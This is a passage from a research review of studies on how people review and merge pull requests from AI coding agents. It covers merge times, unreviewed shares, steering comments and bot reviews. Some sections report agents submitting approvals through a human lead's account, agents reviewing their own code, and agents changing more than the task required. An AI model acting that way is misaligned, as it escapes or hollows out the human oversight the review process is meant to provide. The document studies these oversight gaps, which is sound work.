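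In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of resolved agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compares only pull requests meant to improve performance. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the humans', but the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents and more than two and a half hours for humans. Agents' pull requests can merge less often but much faster if people quickly accept the ones they wanted and leave or close the rest.

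These times depend heavily on the repository. Russo estimates that differences between repositories account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests take to reach a decision, after adjusting for the agent, the kind and size of change, and the repository's popularity, age and size. He measures time on a logarithmic scale so that a few very long waits don't dominate. Within the same 280 repositories, the variation between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agent pull requests as for human ones. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times that in an average repository for agent pull requests, and 2.2 times for human ones. Some projects seem to handle agent pull requests right away, while others leave them waiting.

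More recent breakdowns by agent are scarce. Amplifying sampled merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026 in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for Codex, 17 minutes for Devin, 25 minutes for Claude Code, 43 minutes for Copilot and 4.3 hours for Cursor. These figures are rough because the sample had 230 pull requests spread over six agents, but they suggest that very fast merges were still normal in mid-2026, and not only for Codex.

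### The submitter's standing

According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Tsay and colleagues (2014) studied 659,501 pull requests and found that earlier interaction with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. Wyrich and colleagues (2021) found that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people.

In Russo's sample, project owners or members launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests but opened only 27.8% of the human ones. People with no formal association with the project accounted for less than 5% of each group. The true share launched by owners or members may be higher, because Russo couldn't identify the developer behind a fifth of the agent pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's.

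Yoshioka and colleagues fitted regressions to AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones, using 64 features. The submitter's attributes supplied 76% of the agent model's explanatory power and 69% of the human model's. The main attribute was whether the same account opened and merged the pull request, which was true of 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. When it was true, the odds of a merge were about 5,400 times as high for aghent pull requests and 219 times as high for human ones.

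An effect of 5,400 is too large to accept without question. If unmerged pull requests have no merging account on record, only merged ones can count as opened and merged by the same account, so the model is partly using the outcome to predict itself. The variable also separates the agents, because Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. The first three supplied about 80% of the merged agent pull requests, so 77.5% is close to the highest value possible if the bots never merged their own work. The models' accuracy fits this explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.90 and 0.997 for the three agents that use the developer's account, but 0.78 for Copilot and 0.81 for Devin.

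*On Autopilot?* (2026) groups contributors by how much of the code they own. When people worked with AI, merged pull requests from contributors who owned no code took an average of 0.18 days, against 1.03 days for those in the top half by ownership. Without AI, the contributors who owned no code were slower, at 3.68 days against 2.32. Most of the fast merges had no review or comment from anyone else, so many of these contributors probably had permission to merge even though they owned no code.

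### Two regressions that disagree about review

Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. Yoshioka and colleagues found that more review activity went with fewer merges for agents, but with more merges for humans. Both used the same AIDev subset. The regressions differ in these ways:

| | Nachuma and Zibran | Yoshioka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
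| Outcome | Merged or closed; open cases left out | Merged or not; open cases count as not merged |
| Review | At least one review, and time to the first | Number of comments, among 26 review features |
| Submitter | Not in the model | Includes whether the submitter also merged |
| Result for agents | A review goes with higher odds of merging | Each extra comment goes with 2.8% lower odds |
| Result for humans | Not studied | Each extra comment goes with 2.7% higher odds |

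The results are compatible. A review may be only an approval, which some projects require before a merge, so in those projects the review variable partly records the decision to accept. Ten comments more often mean that something is wrong. Both findings would appear if some pull requests were approved without remarks and others were abandoned after long arguments.

The treatment of open pull requests widens the difference between the results. A pull request still under discussion at the cutoff may have many comments, and Yoshioka and colleagues count it as unmerged. This affects Copilot most, because it had the most comments per pull request and an unusually large share still open.

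Feedback may also go with a higher merge rate for one agent and a lower one for another. A Copilot draft that gets no response probably stays open or gets closed, whereas the most likely reason for a Codex pull request to get no response is that its user has already merged it. Among closed Codex pull requests with feedback from someone else, Pinna and colleagues found a merge rate of 77.9%, lower than the 82.6% for all Codex pull requests, even though the latter figure includes open ones. For Copilot, the rate was higher with feedback, 68.0% against 43.0%, though leaving out open cases accounts for some of the difference. Nachuma and Zibran added a term for each agent to their model, which lets the merge rate vary by agent but not the effect of a review.

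*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports a third regression, in which neither the number of review comments nor the number of revisions was significant. Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests and found that all 30 merged ones had gone through a productive exchange with a reviewer. Most merged agent pull requests were merged within minutes, so those 30 can't be typical, and the sample mainly shows what happens when a review does take place. Together, these studies give no good reason to think that reviewing an agent's pull request makes a merge more or less likely.

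### Using these figures to judge scrutiny

A short time to merge limits how long anyone could have spent reading the pull request on GitHub before it merged. If a large change merges after two minutes, nobody studied it there, but a developer using Codex or Claude Code may have read it before the pull request opened.

A pull request may take a long time to merge because it sat in a queue, so a long merge time doesn't show that anyone read it carefully. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written pull requests waited longer for review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company later introduced AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many pull requests without requiring anyone to read faster.

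The merge rate is even less informative about scrutiny. A project whose reviewers read every line and one whose reviewers read nothing can both merge 90% of what they receive, if contributors to the careful project submit only good work. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) could predict acceptance from information available when a pull request opened, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) above 0.95. Always predicting "merged" for AIDev's closed agent pull requests would already score about 0.87. They could explain time to merge only modestly, and suggest that reviewers' availability and the project's workflow play a major role.

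Splitting the waiting time into stages would help researchers estimate the time available for reading. *Who Approved This?* separates two stages, the time from opening the pull request to the first approval by someone other than the author, and the time from the last approval to the merge. For a closer estimate, researchers would also need to know when the code was ready and when a second person first opened it. GitHub's public record often includes the first of these times, at least for drafts, but not the second.

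## Counts of who reviewed, if anyone

Most of the agent pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset have no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for review comments on all 33,596 of them, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, and separated people's comments from those of machines:

| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share |
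|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Machines only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and machines | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

A person therefore commented in 15.9% of cases. People and machines both commented on 31.1% of the pull requests that had any review. The paper's text gives this figure as 40.3%, which doesn't match its table and looks like the count of 4,034 with a decimal point added.

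*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a later study of follow-up fixes, cites 61.4% as the share of agent pull requests without human review. That figure is actually the share with no review at all, by humans or bots. The share without human review is 23 percentage points higher.

Duma and colleagues also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. Reviewers often approve without commenting on specific lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers public projects from AI developers between October 2025 and June 2026. Depending on the month, people other than the author formally reviewed 62–79% of merged pull requests with a detectable AI mark and about 80% of those without one, but only 20–26% of all these pull requests had an inline comment from a person. Duma and colleagues would count a short written remark as review but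 not a bare approval, so the true share without human review is probably below 84.1%, and could be far below it.

### Agent and human work in the same repositories

AIDev's human pull requests come from only some of the subset's repositories. In the dataset's first version, Li and colleagues took them from projects with at least 500 stars. Duma and colleagues compared human and agent authors in the repositories that had pull requests from both. They first removed 1,044 of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests, which bots or agents had created.

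| Who reviewed | 9,616 agent pull requests | 5,574 human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Machines only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and machines | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared repositories, people commented on agent and human pull requests at nearly the same rate (30.1% and 30.8%). Outside them, people commented on only 10.2% of agent pull requests, and 74.4% had no review. The low overall rate of human participation therefore depends a lot on which projects use agents heavily. The comparison between agent and human pull requests doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so one group may have needed more review than the other.

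Reviews by people alone were much rarer for agents' pull requests than for people's. Part of that difference may come from counting an agent's replies on its own pull request as machine reviews. If a person comments on Copilot's pull request and Copilot replies, the pull request may be counted as reviewed by both a person and a machine, whereas the same exchange between two people would count as review by people alone.

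### Steering comments

Agent and human pull requests differ much more in the kind of comments people leave than in how often people take part. A steering comment tells an agent what to do next, such as fix a failing test or update a branch. In the shared repositories, steering comments made up 25.9% of people's comments on agent pull requests and 1.6% of their comments on human ones.

Duma and colleagues counted a comment as human review unless it matched one of two sets of text patterns. The first set matched an agent's name paired with a command such as "run", "fix" or "rebase", and the second matched commands to CI and other automation. They checked 800 comments by hand and found that the patterns had sorted 96.5% correctly.

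What remains is counted as human review, but it includes comments with little substance, such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), "thanks" and reminders to rerun tests. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive feedback, but their annotators disagreed too often. The steering share is probably an undercount, because until August 2025 Copilot acted on comments that didn't mention it by name, and the patterns would have missed many such instructions.

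Among pull requests with any human participation, the counts work out to an average of 1.4 comments in the generously labeled "human review" category on agent pull requests and 2.4 on human ones. Agent pull requests therefore got less ordinary discussion, even though the share with a human comment was nearly the same for both groups.

Some steering involves review. Telling an agent to fix a failing test may require only a look at the CI result, but telling it to handle a missing case in a particular function requires reading that function. If a person had written the pull request, the second remark would probably be a review comment addressed to them. The 25.9% therefore measures how people address agents, and only partly how closely they read the code.

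### Why 61.4%, 28.9% and 34.5% can all be right

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much agent work goes unreviewed. In their 2,860 repositories, an average of 34.5% of a project's merged agent pull requests had no human review, compared with 30.5% of its merged human ones. The agent data come mostly from May 2025 to February 2026. This gives three estimates for agent pull requests, and they differ in several ways at once:

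| | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Duma and colleagues | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Pull requests | All, merged or not | All, merged or not | Merged only |
| Repositories | AIDev's 2,807 popular ones | Those that also have human pull requests in AIDev | 2,860 with at least ten stars and both kinds of author |
| Calculation | One pooled share | One pooled share | Average of each project's share |
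| Machine review counts as review | Yes | Yes | No |

The 61.4% and 28.9% figures differ only in which repositories they cover. A few projects can greatly change a pooled figure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) started from 19,403 AIDev pull requests, and one repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of them. Those roughly 7,600 pull requests equal more than a fifth of the detailed subset. If none of them had a review, leaving out mochi would lower the 61.4% to about 50%.

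Averaging by project avoids this problem but measures something different. Suppose one project merges 900 agent pull requests and reviews none, while nine others each merge ten and leave one unreviewed. The pooled unreviewed share is 92% (909 of 990 pull requests), but the average of the ten projects' shares is only 19%. The pooled figure is the right one for estimating how much agent code was merged without review, and the average is better for describing what projects usually do.

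The 34.5% average in Agarwal and colleagues' data can mislead because it comes largely from a minority of projects that often skipped review. The median project left almost no merged agent pull requests unreviewed in any month. The average also covers the whole period, including the early months when review coverage was lower, which partly explains why it is so far above the pooled share of about 12% for February 2026.

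Counting only human comments changes the figures even more, raising the 61.4% to 84.1% and the 28.9% to 69.9%. There is a good case for excluding machine reviews when the question is about human oversight, especially since some come from the same agent that wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined review conversations in 300 projects that used AI reviewers a lot. In about 930 conversations an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of those the same agent had written it. The study classified each conversation by who opened the pull request and who commented first, so some of these "reviews" may just be an agent commenting on its own work.

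Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, but that probably doesn't explain why their figure of 34.5% is so much lower than 69.9%. The averaging, the later period and the different projects are more likely reasons. In *On Autopilot?*, which also uses AIDev, 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help had no comment or review from another person, compared with 59.9% of those closed without a merge. If the same pattern holds in Agarwal and colleagues' projects, counting only merged pull requests would raise their estimate.

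Review coverage also varies with the type of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent pull requests for tests had no human review, compared with 41% for refactoring and 25% for bug fixes. The rates for human-written pull requests were between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which agent changes to review based on perceived risk. That would be a sensible use of limited time, but skipping review of tests is questionable if people then rely on those tests to accept other changes.

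### Coverage in June 2026

The most recent broad count comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its opening. The figures for June 2026 were:

| Merged pull requests | Number | Reviewed, pooled | Reviewed, average across repositories |
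|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI mark | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Without an AI mark | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| From high-volume accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% |

When all pull requests are pooled, those marked as AI work are reviewed less often than unmarked ones, by nearly eight percentage points. The gap disappears when the rates are averaged across repositories, with more weight given to repositories that have more active core contributors. This is probably because some repositories with many AI-marked pull requests and relatively few core contributors review less overall. There is little sign here that projects generally review marked work less often than unmarked work.

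The high-volume group consists of the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. The researchers removed these accounts from the other two groups and didn't check what their pull requests contained. Some may run many agents, and others may make routine automated updates that need little review. If many of them do use agents, leaving them out makes the coverage of marked work look better than it is.

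These rates are much higher than those from AIDev, but we can't attribute the difference to better habits alone. They include bare approvals, which Duma and colleagues' figures exclude. The repositories also belong to prominent AI developers, which probably have more paid staff available to review than most open-source projects.

### Whether the agent is an author or a tool

The developer who assigned the task counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is treated as an author, but not if it is treated as a tool. The main comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' data reverses depending on this choice.

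They sorted merged pull requests by which people took part in the review, then averaged the shares across projects:

| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For agent pull requests, "the author" usually means the developer who set the agent to work. If the agent is treated as a tool, only the last two rows count as independent review, which gives 25.4% for agent pull requests and 48.0% for human ones. If the agent is treated as the author, the developer's participation also counts as independent review, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%, above the human one.

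Agarwal and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within each of 1,553 projects. Agent pull requests still had author-only review more often, so differences between projects don't fully explain the gap. The results were more favourable when they counted only pull requests with some human review. They examined each project month by month, and about half of these project-months had no author-only reviews. Projects that review agent work therefore often bring in a second person.

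*On Autopilot?* shows that whether a pull request gets outside feedback depends heavily on which account opens it. The paper divides AIDev's closed pull requests into those opened from agents' own accounts, such as Copilot's, and those people opened from their own accounts with an agent's help. It adds 174,567 human pull requests from AIDev's repositories over the same period. A pull request counts as having no outside feedback if nobody except its creator or an AI bot commented on it or reviewed it.

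| Who opened it | Merged pull requests | No outside feedback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A person using an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| A person, with no agent identified | 140,042 | 19.8% |

When a developer comments on a pull request that they asked Copilot to write, the comment counts as outside feedback because Copilot's account opened the pull request. The same comment on a Codex pull request doesn't count, because the developer's own account opened it. This definition explains part of the gap between 1.7% for Codex and 79.0% for Copilot. Part of the gap is also likely real, since Copilot users often give feedback on GitHub, while Codex users can revise the work before opening a pull request.

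The 1.7% still looks surprisingly low, because it implies outside human feedback on nearly 4,700 merged pull requests from agents' accounts, while Duma and colleagues found human comments on only 5,350 pull requests in the whole subset, merged or not. *On Autopilot?* may count bare approvals and general discussion that the other study missed, or it may have counted some automated comments as human. I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

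Among people using agents, those who owned none of the project's existing code got the least feedback from others. Nobody else commented on or reviewed 86.8% of their merged pull requests, compared with 60.7% for contributors in the top half by code ownership. For human work without an identified agent, the corresponding shares were 23.0% and 14.7%. Like the fast merges in this group, this doesn't necessarily mean that projects accept strangers' code without checking it.

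For some agents, researchers can't treat the agent as a tool and the person who requested the work as the author, even if they prefer to. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, people can give Devin tasks through Slack or a web interface. Devin's account then opens the pull request. If GitHub has no record of who requested it, researchers can't tell whether a later reviewer is that person or someone independent.

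When nobody reviews a human pull request, at least one person has written the code and probably understands it, whereas an unreviewed agent pull request may not have been read by anyone. Fewer people can therefore understand agent code than human code even when both are reviewed at the same rate. The number of people who have written or read each change would be a more useful measure, but public records don't provide that number.

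### Approvals and merges by authors

*Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests about software performance in the same repositories. An account other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of the agent pull requests and 95% of the human ones. Such an account approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. The difference remained after adjusting for size, repository and the author's association with the project.

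Projects merged 95% of approved agent pull requests and 96% of approved human ones. Without an approval, they merged 12% of agent pull requests and 61% of human ones, and in 88% of those unapproved human merges, the author merged their own pull request. In airbytehq/airbyte, for example, another person approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 were merged.

These percentages imply that about 81% of merged agent pull requests had an approval from another account, compared with about 64% of merged human ones. Agent work therefore appears to get independent approval more often than human work among merged pull requests, though less often among all pull requests. Someone else usually has to accept work from an agent's bot account, while a trusted human contributor can often merge without waiting for approval. However, the account that approves the agent's work may belong to the person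 who asked the agent to do it.

### One person per pull request

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, looked at how many people handle each agent pull request. They used 25,264 merged or closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from 2,361 AIDev repositories, all created between May and July 2025. In 78.9%, one person both reviewed the pull request and committed code to it. Another 9.8% had one reviewer and no human commits, and 11.3% involved two or more people. (The paper's count for the largest group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the full sample, so its percentages seem to use slightly different totals.)

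The classification has no category for pull requests that nobody reviewed, so it seems to show much more review than Duma and colleagues found. Most of these reviewers can't have left a comment, because so few pull requests in the subset have one from a human. Raida and Hou also collected the names of people who merged or closed each pull request, so some of their "reviewers" may have done only that.

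The human commits are uncertain too, because the study treats a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contains an agent's name or a similar marker. Codex's commits often lack one, which is why Khosravani and Mockus's commit search missed nearly all of AIDev's Codex repositories. Many of the commits attributed to the reviewing developer may therefore be Codex's own. The 78.9% is decent evidence that one human account handled most agent pull requests, but much weaker evidence that one person read and revised the code.

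Agent pull requests in larger projects more often involved several people, though most still involved only one. Some small projects have a single maintainer, so they can't provide independent review no matter who writes the code. Projects with one to five contributors averaged about 50 agent pull requests over the three months, far more than larger projects, although the median was only one or two at every project size. A few unusually active small projects could therefore account for much of the one-person total.

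More agent work didn't seem to bring in more reviewers. Raida said in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* that even in small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, one reviewer handled most of them. The merge rate was 81.2% with one person and 80.3% with several. The similar rates don't rule out a benefit from a second person, because the tasks differed. One person most often handled new features, while groups most often handled fixes. A second reviewer could also improve a change without affecting whether it gets merged.

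### Approvals from people's accounts

Nearly all of these counts treat a review from a person's account as a review by that person. *Who Approved This?* shows how this can fail at a start-up with a three-person engineering team. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company made 263 merges into its main code, excluding those from dependency bots. All had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval through the technical lead's account.

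GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the lead. The lead had made some of the decisions personally and asked an agent to pass them on, but had left others to agents. Because there is no record of which were which, even the lead can't establish who decided each one, so the 71 approvals can't be counted as proven cases of missing human judgement.

The other approvals may also have involved agents. One engineer used review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft reviews, then checked their findings before posting. In such a review, a person makes a decision but may not have read every line.

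Studies usually remove bot accounts before counting human reviews, but this filter misses agents that use a person's login, as happened at one small company. A single company isn't enough to establish how common this is. Machine approvals under Copilot's own name are easier to separate. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but according to GitHub, the assessment alone doesn't count towards merge requirements.

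## What reviewers write on agent pull requests

When reviewers leave inline comments on an agent's pull request, they most often ask whether the code does the right thing. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, categorized 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent pull requests from AIDev's detailed subset. Fewer than a tenth of the subset's pull requests had such comments, so the results don't cover the rest.

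To find the themes, they grouped comments with similar vocabulary and used GPT-5 to combine the groups into twelve themes. A smaller language model, Gemma 3, then gave each comment one theme. One person labelled 571 of the comments as a check, and the model agreed with that person on 78.6% of them. It produced usable labels for 19,007 comments in all:

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and functional correctness | 38.5% |
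| Simplifying code or removing redundancy | 14.0% |
| Documentation and logs | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10.0% |
| Tests | about 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | about 1% |

The remaining comments were about CI and command-line tools. The 10% about undoing things fits a common complaint that agents change more than the task requires.

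Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of merged ones. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of rejected pull requests and 12.5% of merged ones. People may polish the documentation of a change they intend to keep, which would explain the second difference. The security result is based on only about 27 rejected pull requests. Haider and Zimmermann also tested many themes without correcting for the number of tests, and the model's labels are wrong often enough to obscure small differences.

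The themes also mix human and machine comments, because the study reports no filter for bots. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) used the same 19,450 comments in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, though their abstract calls them pull requests. In the largest group they examined, 52% of pull requests had at least one machine comment.

Some agents' pull requests also attract far more comments than others. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* removed empty entries and bot posts from AIDev's comments and reviews, leaving 28,961. Copilot's pull requests received 57% of these, Devin's 23% and Codex's 13%. Comments pooled across AIDev's agents are therefore mostly about Copilot's and Devin's work, even though Codex opened most of the pull requests.

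### Longer conversations, fewer questions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compares people's comments on agent and human code. It covers 278,790 inline conversations from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. People started 116,874 of these on human-written code and 6,519 on agent-written code.

Conversations about agent code were 11.8% longer than those about human code. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about 0.2 comments. These averages include replies. When a person commented on agent code, the agent replied in about two thirds of conversations, so people wrote at most about 1.3 comments per conversation. The extra length is therefore weak evidence that reviewers worked harder, since an agent may answer remarks that a human author would fix without replying.

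Some of the extra discussion is wasted. In one 16-turn conversation from the Agoric/agoric-sdk project, a reviewer asked Copilot to move some changes into a separate pull request. Copilot said it would, but later said it couldn't create pull requests.

Comments on human and agent code differed more in content than in number. Reviewers asked a question in about 43% of their opening comments on human code and 23% of those on agent code. They made a suggestion without asking a question or stating a weakness in 11.7% of opening comments on human code and 32.6% of those on agent code. This fits Duma and colleagues' finding that people often steer agents. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, but they also learn the reasons behind a change by asking questions.

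Khelifi and colleagues looked at interventions, which include decisions and direct edits to the code as well as comments. In AIDev, people intervened in 52.2% of agent pull requests and 83.6% of human ones. When they intervened in agent work, more code changed and the process took longer. That could mean agent work needs more correction, or that people save their effort for the difficult cases.

Most interventions on agent work (58.0%) were guidance, such as limiting what the agent did or enforcing a project's conventions. Decisions made up 21.2%, direct code changes 17.1% and operational interventions 3.7%. Farrag notes that the median pull request had no inline comment, which means many interventions were not inline comments.

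Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, with the largest difference for Devin. They suggest that reviewers engage more actively with agent work. Their result is consistent with a median of zero, because a few long discussions can raise the average even if the typical pull request gets no comments.

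*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) follows the steps Copilot took before and after human feedback. It found a median of two interventions per pull request, though some had 25. Most interventions asked for small improvements or fixes, and Copilot had usually done most of its work before the first one.

### Comments that point to code elsewhere

Farrag looked for comments that name existing code outside the change, as one visible sign that a reviewer considered how the change fits the rest of the project. Counts of comments and themes don't show whether a reviewer did this.

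In the cybersemics/em project, for example, an agent changed swapParent.ts, and the reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't changed.

Farrag's program detects such comments in four steps:

1. It takes the comment that opens an inline thread, leaving out comments by bots and by the pull request's own author, and those that address an agent by its handle.
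2. It collects file paths, links and module names, along with names of functions or classes that the reviewer formatted as code. It skips names that already appear in the lines under discussion.
3. It looks up each name in the repository as it stood before the pull request, and rejects names that match too many places.
4. It counts the comment if a matching item lies outside the files that the pull request had changed by then.

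A common name can match something by accident, especially in a large repository. To estimate how often this happens, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where any match must be a coincidence. One version of this control used the next repository by size, and another used five random ones, in the same programming language where possible.

A program flagged 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026 as naming existing code outside the change. The controls matched 1.1% and 1.4%, so chance explains only a small part of the result. In a check of 600 comments, about 82% of the program's agent-side flags were correct, but it found only 59% of the true cases. Adjusting for both errors would raise the share to roughly 9%.

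These comments are more common in larger repositories. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files was associated with 35% higher odds of such a comment (95% interval 15% to 59%). The share rose by 2.46 percentage points and the chance matches by 0.57, a net rise of 1.89. Most of the rise seems to occur between small and mid-sized repositories, and the estimates for large ones are too imprecise to show whether it continues.

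Farrag expected a steeper rise for agents, reasoning that an agent sees only part of a large project and needs more pointers to the rest. In the main comparison, the size effect was 1.15 times as large for agents as for people (interval 1.04 to 1.27), a difference just small enough to count as negligible under the study's own rules. The ratio fell to 1.06 (0.92 to 1.22) when Farrag compared pull requests from the same repository and month, and the difference disappeared in another version of the model, so it is not robust. Larger repositories may contain more code worth pointing to.

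The 6.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of comments that involved project knowledge. If it measured familiarity with the project, insiders should have named outside code more often than outsiders, but they were no more likely to do so. A reviewer can also apply a convention without naming any file. The measure is better evidence that some reviewers look beyond the changed lines than of how many do.

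### Reviews by machines alone

Chowdhury and Ferdous asked whether code-review agents can take over from people. They looked at 2,456 agent pull requests whose reviews contained only general comments, with no approval, dismissal or request for changes, and grouped them by who had commented:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
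| People and machines | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The gap between machine-only and human-only review is 23 percentage points. Leaving out open pull requests reduces it to about 20.

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that human involvement substantially improves outcomes, but they acknowledge that correlation doesn't imply causation. The comparison can't show that human review caused more merges, because people choose which pull requests to comment on. Suppose a bot comments on all 100 of a project's agent pull requests. The maintainers comment on the 50 that look promising and merge 35 of them. They don't comment on the other 50 and merge 22 of them. The merge rate is 70% with human comments and 44% without, even if no comment changed any decision.

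The groups may also differ in coding agent, repository and task. Merge rates vary a lot with all three, and the study doesn't adjust for them. Of the 98 machine-only pull requests that closed without a merge, 36 had comments from GitHub's security scanner. The scanner comments when it detects a possible problem, so those changes may have been worse to begin with.

To explain the lower merge rate, Chowdhury and Ferdous scored how useful the machines' comments were. They searched for keywords about serious problems (crashes, failed builds, security holes, changes that break other programs) and about important ones (architecture, performance, maintainability), then checked the matches by hand. A pull request's score is the percentage of its comments that address these subjects.

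In 60.2% of the 98 closed cases, the score was 30% or lower. The study didn't score the 127 machine-reviewed pull requests that were merged, or any human comments, so we can't tell whether noisy comments are more common on rejected pull requests or common everywhere. The score also gives no credit for a comment that correctly points out a missing test or a confusing name, unless it uses one of the keywords.

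*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* tested reviewers' suggestions more directly, by checking whether the replacement code they proposed ended up in the merged version. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and 16.6% of those from code-review agents. The agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so the number adopted was nearly the same, at about 14,500 from each. The drawback is having to sort through the roughly 73,000 agent suggestions that were not adopted. Almost all the agents' reviews were of human-written code, so these rates may not hold for agent pull requests.

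In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate 7,416 bot comments on agent pull requests from AIDev on a scale of 1 to 10, after checking it against human ratings. The comments averaged 6.9 for relevance and 8.7 for conciseness. Relevance tended to be lower on pull requests with more bot comments, but the association was weak.

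They also found that pull requests with more relevant bot comments were slightly less likely to be merged, perhaps because relevant comments can identify real defects. Merge rates are therefore a poor way to judge whether a review was useful, since part of a reviewer's job is to stop bad changes.

### How agents describe their work

Reviewers usually read a pull request's description before its code, and agents write very different descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* compared the descriptions on features such as length, headings, lists and polite phrases. The table also shows how people responded, with comments per pull request calculated from the study's totals.

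| Agent | Typical style | Comments per pull request | Median time to merge or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Headings and lists | 0.2 | 1 minute |
| Cursor | Polite, mostly plain text | 0.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis and standardised titles | 2.0 | 2 hours |
| Devin | Standardised titles, many separate commits | 1.4 | 9 hours |
| Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 3.3 | 13 hours |

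The study associates well-structured descriptions with faster responses and decisions. This is plausible, but the study compares only five agents, and only Codex uses headings and lists a lot. Codex users can also finish checking the work before a pull request exists, which would explain the faster responses and decisions just as well. A better test would compare structured and unstructured descriptions from the same agent in the same project.

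The tone of review comments was a poor predictor of acceptance. Cursor's pull requests drew the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. According to *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, negative comments are often about presentation and don't mean the reviewer rejects the code.

### A closely reviewed project

In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub describes how the dotnet/runtime team used Copilot between May 2025 and March 2026. The repository contains the core of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and mistakes there can affect millions of developers. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, so Toub isn't a neutral source, but he explains what reviewers were thinking, which the large datasets can't show.

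Copilot opened 878 pull requests there, each at the request of someone with maintainer rights. The team merged 535, closed 253 and left 90 open, a merge rate of 67.9% excluding the open ones. The rate was 87.1% for Microsoft employees and 79.7% for outside contributors. Fifty-six of the closed Copilot pull requests contained no changes, and excluding them raises Copilot's rate to about 73%. Toub warns that people gave Copilot more limited tasks than they took on themselves, so even the adjusted rates don't cover comparable work.

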